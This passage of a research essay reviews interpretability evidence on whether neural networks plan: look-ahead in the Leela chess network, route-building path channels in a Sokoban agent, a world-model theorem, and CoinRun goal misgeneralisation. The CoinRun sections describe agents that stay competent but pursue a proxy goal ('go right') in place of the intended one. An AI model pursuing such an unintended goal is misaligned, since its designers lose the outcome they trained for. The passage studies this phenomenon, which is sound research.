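The best-developed objection came from the LessWrong user p.b., in the comments on Jenner's (2024) post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In p.b.'s view, Leela could have learned multi-move patterns instead of a procedure for looking ahead.

On this account, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h column. It then learns exceptions. The move fails if Black has a knight on g2, because it guards h4. It also fails if Black has a bishop on d2, because the bishop can block the check on h6. Such a network never works through the moves, but it must still use information about h4 to tell whether the pattern applies. Patching h4 would therefore ruin its answer, as it did in the network Jenner and colleagues tested.

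The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar positions. Suppose no bishop had blocked this checkmate in the training games. A network that had learned only the pattern would still recommend the knight move. A network that looked ahead would reject it by combining three general facts: rooks attack along columns, bishops move along diagonals, and a piece in between blocks a check.

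Jenner replied that there is no clear boundary between pattern recognition and looking ahead. A network could memorise the pattern for these exact squares, or learn a form that also covers the mirror image on the other side of the board. It could also learn a pattern for all checkmates by a rook, or for traps that win a queen instead of the king. Generalising further in this way eventually produces a search algorithm. He would put Leela somewhere in the middle, since the attention heads he and his colleagues found are active in a broad range of positions. In p.b.'s view, all of these are still pattern recognition, however broad the pattern, because looking ahead means playing through the moves and examining the resulting position.

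Further work on Leela also places it between a network that memorizes each tactic separately and one that treats all lines alike. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. The fifth move's target square mattered in most types of puzzle. The seventh move's had a small effect, though a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. The head in layer 12 responded to a sequence of squares, such as two moves to the same square followed by one elsewhere, whether the sequence began at the first move or the third. That makes it more general than a separate memory for each tactic. But this head mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more when it didn't. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated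 pattern matching.

Tests on unfamiliar positions address p.b.'s criterion more directly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different network of 270 million parameters and tested it on situations very unlike its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found strong moves in unusual puzzles. It also adapted its play somewhat to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, but played it less well than programs that search. Overall, the network did better than expected from memorising whole patterns but worse than expected from a general search procedure.

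### Composed problems and the predicted chance of winning

p.b. later ran a test on Leela, presented as a way to find out whether Chollet is right that transformers do curve fitting, which p.b. took to mean memorisation with little generalisation. The test used composed problems, which chess enthusiasts invent to be surprising and hard to guess, and which therefore look unlike positions from real games. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German association for chess composition, p.b. kept the 1,895 that followed the normal rules and had exactly one winning move. In 1,274 of them White could force checkmate in fewer than ten moves, by the usual count in which a mate in two means two moves by White.

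Besides the policy, Leela's network outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. p.b. reasoned that if the network finds a winning move by following the line to checkmate, it should also predict a win. Longer mates should be harder to find, as they are for people and search programs.

Neither prediction held. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but it solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones. Its predicted chance of winning was about 40% when it found the winning move and about 30% when it missed it, regardless of the mate's length. When White had far fewer pieces, the predicted chance fell to almost zero even in problems Leela solved. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, but granted that a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead would also fit the results.

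Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may often choose the right first move because the move looks natural, without representing why it wins. He and his colleagues had discarded such cases by removing every puzzle that the weak network found easy. He offered to test this explanation if p.b. shared the problems.

The low predictions indicate that Leela probably had not followed a line to checkmate in most of these problems. The policy and the predicted chances come from the same 15 layers, and Jenner and colleagues reported in a later version of their paper that the look-ahead results hold for both. If Leela had followed a line to checkmate, that information should have been available to raise the predicted chance. The result about depth is harder to interpret. A mate in eight takes 15 moves by Jenner and colleagues' count, and Cruz found only faint traces of look-ahead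 at seven, so heuristics must choose the first move there anyway. Mates in two are within range, and reliable look-ahead should have made them the easiest. But as p.b. noted, composers of short problems have only the first move or two to surprise the solver, so those moves are probably the least natural.

By the end, Jenner and p.b. disagreed less than their titles suggested. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. p.b. acknowledged having argued against claims of search and deliberate reasoning, when the original paper had claimed only look-ahead.

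### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found that Leela often fails to play a checkmate it seems to have worked out. They adapted the logit lens, which converts a network's internal state after each layer into the output the network would give if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move was Leela's first choice at some middle layer, but a different move had replaced it by the final layer. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

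Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles, with similar though somewhat weaker results. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move in up to 79% of cases, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They also looked at forgotten puzzles in which patching revealed look-ahead and the correct move was still first just before the final layer. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, so in at least those cases the solution had depended on the future move.

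The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's formulas for king safety and threats to measure which kinds of move each layer favours, and found that the late layers shift towards safe play.

To test whether this shift causes the override, they added a fixed adjustment to the internal state just before the final layer, in the direction that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this adjustment, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. But it also solved about a third of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer without the adjustment, so some of the improvement comes from bolder play, which suits puzzles, rather than from recovering solutions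 the network had already found.

The training target did not cause the override. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the loss function would have penalised the network's choice. The preference for safety is probably a heuristic that works well in ordinary games but that the network also applies in positions where it is wrong. The final layer, which applies this heuristic, still improves play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network, the complete network earned a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for moves read out just before that layer.

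These findings are hard for both sides to explain. A network made only of heuristics would be unlikely to contain working look-ahead that its own output contradicts, but a system that selects moves because of where they lead should not abandon a forced checkmate for a quiet move. Look-ahead is one of several influences on Leela's choice of move, and often not the strongest.

### One line or several

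Most of the evidence so far concerns a single line of play. In his post, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without searching. It might consider one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, play a move that looks safe without examining where that move leads. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but he and his colleagues did not follow up their observations with a systematic test.

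He told Filan about puzzles in which either of two first moves leads to checkmate. Leela's predicted chance of winning stayed high when the researchers interfered with its representation of one of these moves, but dropped when they interfered with both. This is what one would expect if the network takes the better of two options, but they tried it on only a handful of positions.

Cruz tested alternative lines on a larger scale. From more than four million puzzles, he selected 609 in which Leela gave similar probabilities to two first moves and each had a clear continuation. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the network was using information about where both lines lead. Part of this effect arises because the move probabilities must add up to 1. Anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others, even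 if the network never compares the lines internally.

A study of a newer Leela network suggests that the comparison does happen mostly at the output. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into features that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a bishop's control of a square. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. Leela seems to assess candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. Its design encourages this by calculating each move's final score from the squares where that move starts and ends.

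Lin and colleagues also found a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. A program that tried each move and checked whether the game was over could not miss the checkmate. When the researchers switched off the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, the queen move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to too much weight on defence, much like the older network's bias towards safety.

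Leela, then, probably has a very limited form of search. It scores several first moves at once, and in some positions the scores depend partly on what each move would make possible later. This goes beyond the path-finding network, which followed the only route up a tree, because Leela has to choose between candidates. Nobody has found it doing the rest of what a search program does, which is to try different replies and follow-ups after each candidate, evaluate the resulting positions and pass the best result back to the first move. Jenner told Filan that his team had hoped to find a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader.

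Jenner also doubts that Leela explicitly represents winning, or contains anything that one could edit to make it pursue a different aim, so it probably falls short of the strict definition of an optimiser in this respect too. p.b. suggested testing something similar by training Leela further on helpmates, which are problems in which Black cooperates with White to get checkmated. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly, because the pieces move as before and only the aim of Black's moves has changed, whereas most patterns learned from normal games would be useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to search.

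## A Sokoban agent that builds and revises plans

Leela's policy network learned to match the output of a search program, so a sceptic can attribute its look-ahead to that program. The Sokoban agent learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle from rewards alone, with no search program to imitate. Researchers have since worked out in unusual detail how the agent decides where to push.

### The game and the network

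Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor, where the player has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. If the player pushes a box into a corner that isn't a target, they can keep moving but can no longer win. Other fatal pushes are harder to spot. For example, pushing a box onto the nearest target may block the only way to another target.

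Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 by 10 board. "Model-free" means the network was not given a simulator of the game or a program for planning with one. Its three layers run three times per move, allowing nine sequential steps of computation. Its memory holds a set of numbers for each square of the board and carries over from one move to the next.

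After a billion steps of practice, the network solved 99% of new levels. ATreeC, a network with a built-in tree search, solved 57%. With seven boxes instead of four, the first network's success rate fell by only 3.5%. These scores don't show how the network solves the levels, though. A standard image-recognition design with no memory reached 96% on the four-box levels.

### Whether reinforcement learning counts as curve fitting

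The network outputs a probability for each of the four directions, and the agent moves at random according to those probabilities. Finishing a level earns 10 points, putting a box on a target earns 1, taking it off costs 1, and every step costs a fraction of a point. The network also outputs an estimate, v, of the total reward still to come. Training compares v with the reward g that actually followed a move a, and changes the parameters in proportion to:

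(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the move, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in parameters that makes the move more likely. Fitting a network to an expert's moves uses the same formula with a weight of 1 in place of g − v. Suppose the agent expected 6 points, pushed a box right and collected 9. The weight is 3, so the update is three times as strong as if an expert had demonstrated that push. If the agent had collected 4 points, the weight would be −2 and the push would become less likely.

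The arithmetic is therefore curve fitting with weighted examples, but the examples come from the agent's own play. Nobody supplies correct moves, and each change to the parameters changes which positions the agent reaches next, and so which data it learns from. When Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 1,000 levels, the networks solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on a larger set, whereas ordinary fitting usually gets easier with fewer examples to match. The networks could learn a solution only after finding it by chance, and a larger set contains more easy levels to start from.

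It seems fair to call this curve fitting in a broad sense. If it isn't, the slogan also doesn't apply to the many current systems that learn partly from rewards, including language models that learned to reason this way. But training on outcomes doesn't guarantee that the finished network chooses moves for their outcomes. Training reinforces a heuristic that earns points just as it reinforces a plan, so researchers still had to examine the network's internals to find out whether it was planning.

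### Reading plans from the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of the agent and searched its memory with probes. For each square, one probe used the 32 numbers that a layer stores there to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Both probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had computed information about the agent's future moves that isn't obvious from the position alone.

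When Bush and colleagues drew the first probe's predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that the box couldn't take, then switched to a longer one. In another, a box's route switched to a different target.

The researchers tested whether the agent follows these routes by building levels with a short route and a long one and editing the agent's memory as it played. They added the probe's pattern for "never" on the short route, and its pattern for the direction to take at the start of the long route. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Patterns from random probes worked at most about a third of the time.

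AI agents have since repeated much of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six of them a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without giving them web access. (Chung also worked on the original study.) Their reports recovered an average of 8.33 of the original study's 11 findings, but missed that the network works from both ends of a route. The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but another research system that used the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so memory of the paper probably explains little of the result.

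### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network forms it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found out by reading the network's parameters. The memory consists of 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. In one channel, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. Other channels represent pushes in other directions or the agent's own steps. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 59 of these path channels.

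Whenever a layer runs, it updates each square from the values on that square and its eight neighbours, using 3 by 3 grids of weights called kernels (no relation to Domingos's). The kernels do most of the planning. Consider this small board, with walls on all four sides:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

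Two pushes to the right would trap the box in the corner at D2, with walls beside and below it. The shortest solution is to push it down twice and then right twice. In simplified form, the network finds this as follows:

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets mark the first squares. B2 gets a high value in both the right-push and the down-push channel. C4 gets one in the right-push channel, because a push to the right from there puts a box on the target.
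2. Extension kernels lengthen each route by a square at a time. The forward kernels copy B2's right-push value to C2 and its down-push value to B3. The backward kernel copies C4's right-push value to B4.
3. The downward route reaches B4 and meets the route from the target. A turn kernel, which connects the channels for two directions, links them.
4. The rightward route reaches D2 and runs into the wall. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the backward kernel copies these as well, first to D2, then to C2 and B2. The route fades from its far end.
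5. The channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. The down-push value on B2 is now the larger, so it shuts off the right-push value.

This leaves "down" on B2 and B3 and "right" on B4 and C4. Other kernels copy the first push into the agent's own channels, one square higher, because the agent must stand on B1 to push the box down. They then extend a route from the agent to B1 and select the route's first step.

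The real network does all this at once and spreads each job over several channels. Turn kernels have smaller weights than straight ones, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Some channels hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, which lets the network store two different pushes for the same square, one to make now and one to make later.

### Tests of the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues first erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To account for the larger number of path channels, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

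Next they edited the box and agent channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 88.1% of trials, counting a trial as a success if they could redirect the agent to any of the alternatives.

The researchers tested the pruning step separately, on a 20 by 20 level where the route from the target first runs into a dead end. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the network stopped backing out of the dead end and instead drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on 512 levels, each time when a route was about to fade beside a negative square. It preserved the route in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. To test the competition between routes, they cut the connections between the down-push and right-push channels in a level with two equally good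 routes, and both routes stayed active.

The mechanism also explains why the agent fails on very large boards. Each square passes on slightly less than it receives, so routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 85% of its value, only 9% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, and the route would no longer fade. When Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up these weights, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level after training only on 10 by 10 boards. (Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but their detailed account gives it as 1.2 and reports that 1.4 traps the plan in a loop.) They also had to replace the network's final stage, which accepts only the original board size, with a small probe that reads off the next move.

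This is stronger evidence than a correct prediction about familiar levels, because the researchers used their account of the network to repair a failure. The account is still incomplete. They couldn't interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. But they also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the method isn't specific to one training run.

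### Extra time to think

If the network builds a plan gradually, waiting before the first move should help. Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps, and it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. Bush and colleagues found that the longer the agent waited, the more closely the predicted routes matched its later moves.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six steps of waiting improved the agent's performance by 4.7%. Much of the gain came from avoiding a greedy start. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

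The agent also sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these loops than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers retrained the agent with a "stay put" move that had a smaller penalty than walking, it replaced many of the loops with standing still. Training had apparently taught the agent to delay a push until its plan was ready.

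Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* that such planning can continue from one move to the next. Their four-layer network began a level with more complete plans than their two-layer one, but the smaller network caught up within a few moves and scored almost as well. Networks without a memory scored lower at every size tested. Memory therefore gives the agent extra sequential steps, much as writing out their reasoning does for language models, although the agent's plan never appears as readable text.

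### How close this comes to search

Two of the four questions have clear answers. The network represents future moves, and those representations cause its behaviour. It's harder to say whether it chooses by a score. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching among several, and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search. They looked for a number in the network that gives the value of each plan and found none. Also, the levels where the agent needed to wait longer weren't the ones where A*, a classic search program, has to examine more positions.

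Taufeeque and colleagues revised this in later work because they found that rival routes exist side by side until one suppresses the other. On that basis, they now say the agent is a mesa-optimiser and that the strengths in its path channels act much like a value function, which scores actions by the reward they lead to.

One of their experiments limits that comparison. They started the agent with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer route, whose signal reached the target more strongly. When they left the longer route three squares short, it took the shorter one. The agent normally takes short routes because they connect first, and the researchers found nothing in the path channels that adds up a route's steps. Each route has a strength and the stronger one wins, but the routes compete square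 by square, with no explicit score for a whole plan.

The agent's goal is also hard to change. Moving a target changes the plan, just as a new goal changed the path in the tree-climbing network. But nobody has found a setting that makes the agent push boxes away from targets, because the pull towards targets comes from many kernels at once. Researchers can impose a different plan, but that is not the same as giving the agent a different goal. In the 2024 experiments, once researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent usually made a better one and followed it. A system with a goal would do this, although the edits covered only one square at a time and may have left the old plan intact elsewhere.

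The agent is a borderline case under the strict definition of an optimiser because it generates candidate routes and selects among them, but its objective isn't separate from the machinery used to achieve it. It clearly meets the broader definition of goal-directed computation, and does so more clearly than Leela, whose heuristics often override its look-ahead.

How much this counts against the weak version of the curve-fitting claim depends on how specialized the network is. Its memory is laid out as a map of the board, which suits representing routes. When Guez and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary memory without this layout, the agent solved only 74% of levels, and a network of that kind gained nothing from extra time. However, Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network without any memory and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open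 whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

### What a theorem requires of capable agents

The extension kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after each push. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

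The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent sees the whole state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent also takes a goal as an input, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies:

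|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by making the agent place bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent's goal is either to step left and then have the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or to step right and then have it open more than k times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so it should step towards the more likely result. A good agent steps right when k is 60 and left when k is 80. A perfect agent switches at 70, so its choices reveal the probability that the door opens.

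For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, goals with up to 101 sub-goals are enough to estimate P to within 0.07, and goals with up to 10,001 are enough to estimate it to within 0.007. Richens and colleagues proved that no such estimate is possible for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

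The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban agent, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, which makes some states unreachable from others, and because the agent has one built-in goal instead of accepting new ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. The extension still requires every state to be reachable from every other.

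Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A lookup table with a good action for every goal and situation would meet the conditions too. Even the four-town table contains some information about the roads, since it sends a traveller from A to D through B only if that route is no longer than the direct road. The theorem is therefore compatible with Chollet's picture of a static database, provided the database is large enough. It does rule out an agent that handles many long-range goals with no information about what its actions lead to. But the theorem assumes that competence, so it doesn't show whether training will produce it.

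## The CoinRun agent and the gap between training objective and learned goal

The Sokoban agent pushes boxes onto targets, which is what its designers rewarded. The CoinRun agent also did well in training, but when researchers moved the coin it was supposed to collect, it ran straight past. This looks like pursuit of the wrong goal, but it also looks like the result of fitting a curve to data that didn't include levels with the coin moved.

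### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents play levels they didn't see in training. A program can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The agent's only input was the picture on the screen. It could earn points only by touching the coin, which gave 10 points and ended the level. They tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this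 goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different objective from the one its designers rewarded.

The agent's success rate alone is misleading, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on the agent.

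When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, then found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

Variety in training helped less in a second game, in which a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues instead trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a small region around that corner, the mice still relied partly on location. They stopped only when the region was quite large.

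### Two rules that earn the same reward

An agent that follows the rule "get the coin" and one that follows the rule "go right" earn the same reward in training:

| Rule | Coin at the right end (training) | Coin off the route (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go right | 10 | 0 |

Training uses only the first column, so both rules earn the same rewards. Ordinary curve fitting has the same problem. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on both the line y = x and the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), so both fit them with zero loss. But at x = 4, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10.

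When the training data fit more than one goal, the goal an agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features than the intended objective or that provide more frequent feedback. "Go right" is simpler than "get the coin" because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

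In a third game, the substitute goal was collecting keys. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys that the game displays in a corner to show what the player is carrying.

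The 2% result is surprising because the incentive was so small. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, the agent missed about 40% of the randomly placed coins. If only 2% of training levels have such coins, an agent like that misses 0.8% of the available reward (0.02 × 0.4), which was apparently enough to steer training towards the coin.

Including some training levels where the intended goal and a wrong goal call for different behavior doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about when training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals differ in this way in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal then scores at most α below the best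 possible average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of that best score, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with that agent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because it doesn't account for inductive bias.

One remedy is to let a second program choose the training levels. It looks for levels with the highest regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and what the agent gets. For an agent that only goes right, those are levels with the coin somewhere else, so the agent trains on these rare levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also stays within ε of the best possible reward when the mix of levels changes. In their experiments, existing methods of this type still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal, but less often than ordinary training did.

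We therefore can't infer what an agent learned from the fact that it "was only trained to fit". That fact doesn't rule out a goal, and the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent has the goal its designer intended.

### A goal or a habit of moving right

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agent was aiming for the end of the level. The agent's critic is the part of its network that estimates future reward, like v in the Sokoban agent. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The estimates peaked as the agent reached the final wall, where the coin had always been in training.

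The researchers then made the wall passable. If the agent had been trying to reach the place its critic rated highest, it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

A heuristic such as "move right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce this behaviour without ever representing an outcome. One could also say that the agent's goal is to be as far right as possible, but both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Behaviour that seems aimed at the wrong goal therefore doesn't prove that the agent has an internal goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They didn't look inside the network for representations of future states or candidate moves, which Bush and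 Taufeeque and their colleagues found in the Sokoban agent.

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation using behaviour alone. Their definition compares two explanations of a path, that it came from an "agent" heading for some goal or from a "device" following a fixed heuristic. The path counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under the first explanation. To check this definition, they generated artificial paths on a small grid. The calculated probability of an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location and 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

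The test separates purposeful paths from aimless ones, but "always move right" is a device, so it's unclear how the test would classify the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The mouse is a better candidate for goal-directed computation. Its mazes have only one route between any two points, and the route to the corner may start by leading away from it. A mouse that only preferred moving up and right would get stuck in dead ends. To reach the corner of an unfamiliar maze reliably, the network probably has to compute something about routes, as the tree-climbing network did, though these experiments don't show what.

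Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what such agents prefer in situations their training never covered. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained most of them again with another target. Finally, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

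To see whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each agent and assumed that:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If a cross scores one point more than a ring and two points more than a plus, the agent should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time and over the plus 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even though their reward had never depended on them.

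Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Together, the results suggest that without testing a network, it is hard to guess which feature it will pick up.

Coherent preferences are weaker evidence of planning than they may seem. A network could respond to "cross" and "red" separately, add up the responses for each object and head for the object with the higher total. It would then choose consistently without comparing plans. Look-ahead would be useful for the separate task of finding a route to the chosen object.

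### Whether a loss function can become a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI and has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, describes the general problem in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He writes that training on an exact loss function doesn't create "an explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI then pursues in new environments. His example is that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans invented contraception.

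Yudkowsky also explains why competence might carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training can correct false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the loss on every training example, because that goal never leads to an error. In CoinRun, an agent that misjudged a jump died without reaching the coin, so training improved its jumping. Going right never reduced its reward during training, so training didn't correct that goal.

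Davis quotes Yudkowsky's passage in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* and agrees with the literal claim, but doesn't see why anyone would expect or want anything else. If someone fits a line to some points by minimising squared error, the line doesn't contain a representation of squared-error minimisation. The loss function only determines how the choice of line responds to the data. Davis says that "the model is the dataset" and that it makes no sense to ask what a loss function implies without specifying the data.

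The fitted line doesn't contain the loss, but other fitted functions can. The transformers trained on regression learned to take gradient steps on squared error because every input gave them a new line to fit. What a fitted function contains depends on the task, and fitting a single line is too simple a task to show what fitting can produce in general.

Part of the disagreement is about what "loss function" means. Davis means a general formula such as squared error. Yudkowsky's claim makes more sense if the term covers the whole training objective, including the data or the rules that assign the reward. In this sense, the loss does select behaviour. If training reached the lowest possible loss, the network would act on the training inputs exactly like a system that was trying to minimise the loss.

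*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" as the belief that training produces models that satisfy their specified objective, and argues that it fails in all realistic settings. The network may be unable to represent the best function, the data may be an unrepresentative sample, or training may stop too early. But the CoinRun problem would remain even without these errors, because an agent with a perfect training score could still follow either rule.

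Yudkowsky and Davis therefore agree more than their tone suggests. The game's code rewards touching the coin wherever it is, so an agent that had somehow absorbed the code would have gone to the coin. But the agent never had access to the code, only to its results on levels where the coin was at the end. Davis cites a saying that anyone surprised by their network hasn't looked closely enough at the training data. Someone who looked closely would have seen that the coin never moved, but couldn't have told from this which of the two rules the agent would learn.

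Brown and Young's results also challenge the slogan that the model is the dataset. When two training targets shared a feature, such as their colour, swapping the order of the two training rounds could significantly change an agent's final preferences. The shared feature became more attractive, while the second target's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Two agents trained on the same pair of tasks in different orders can therefore end up with different preferences, as shown by their behaviour.

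### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

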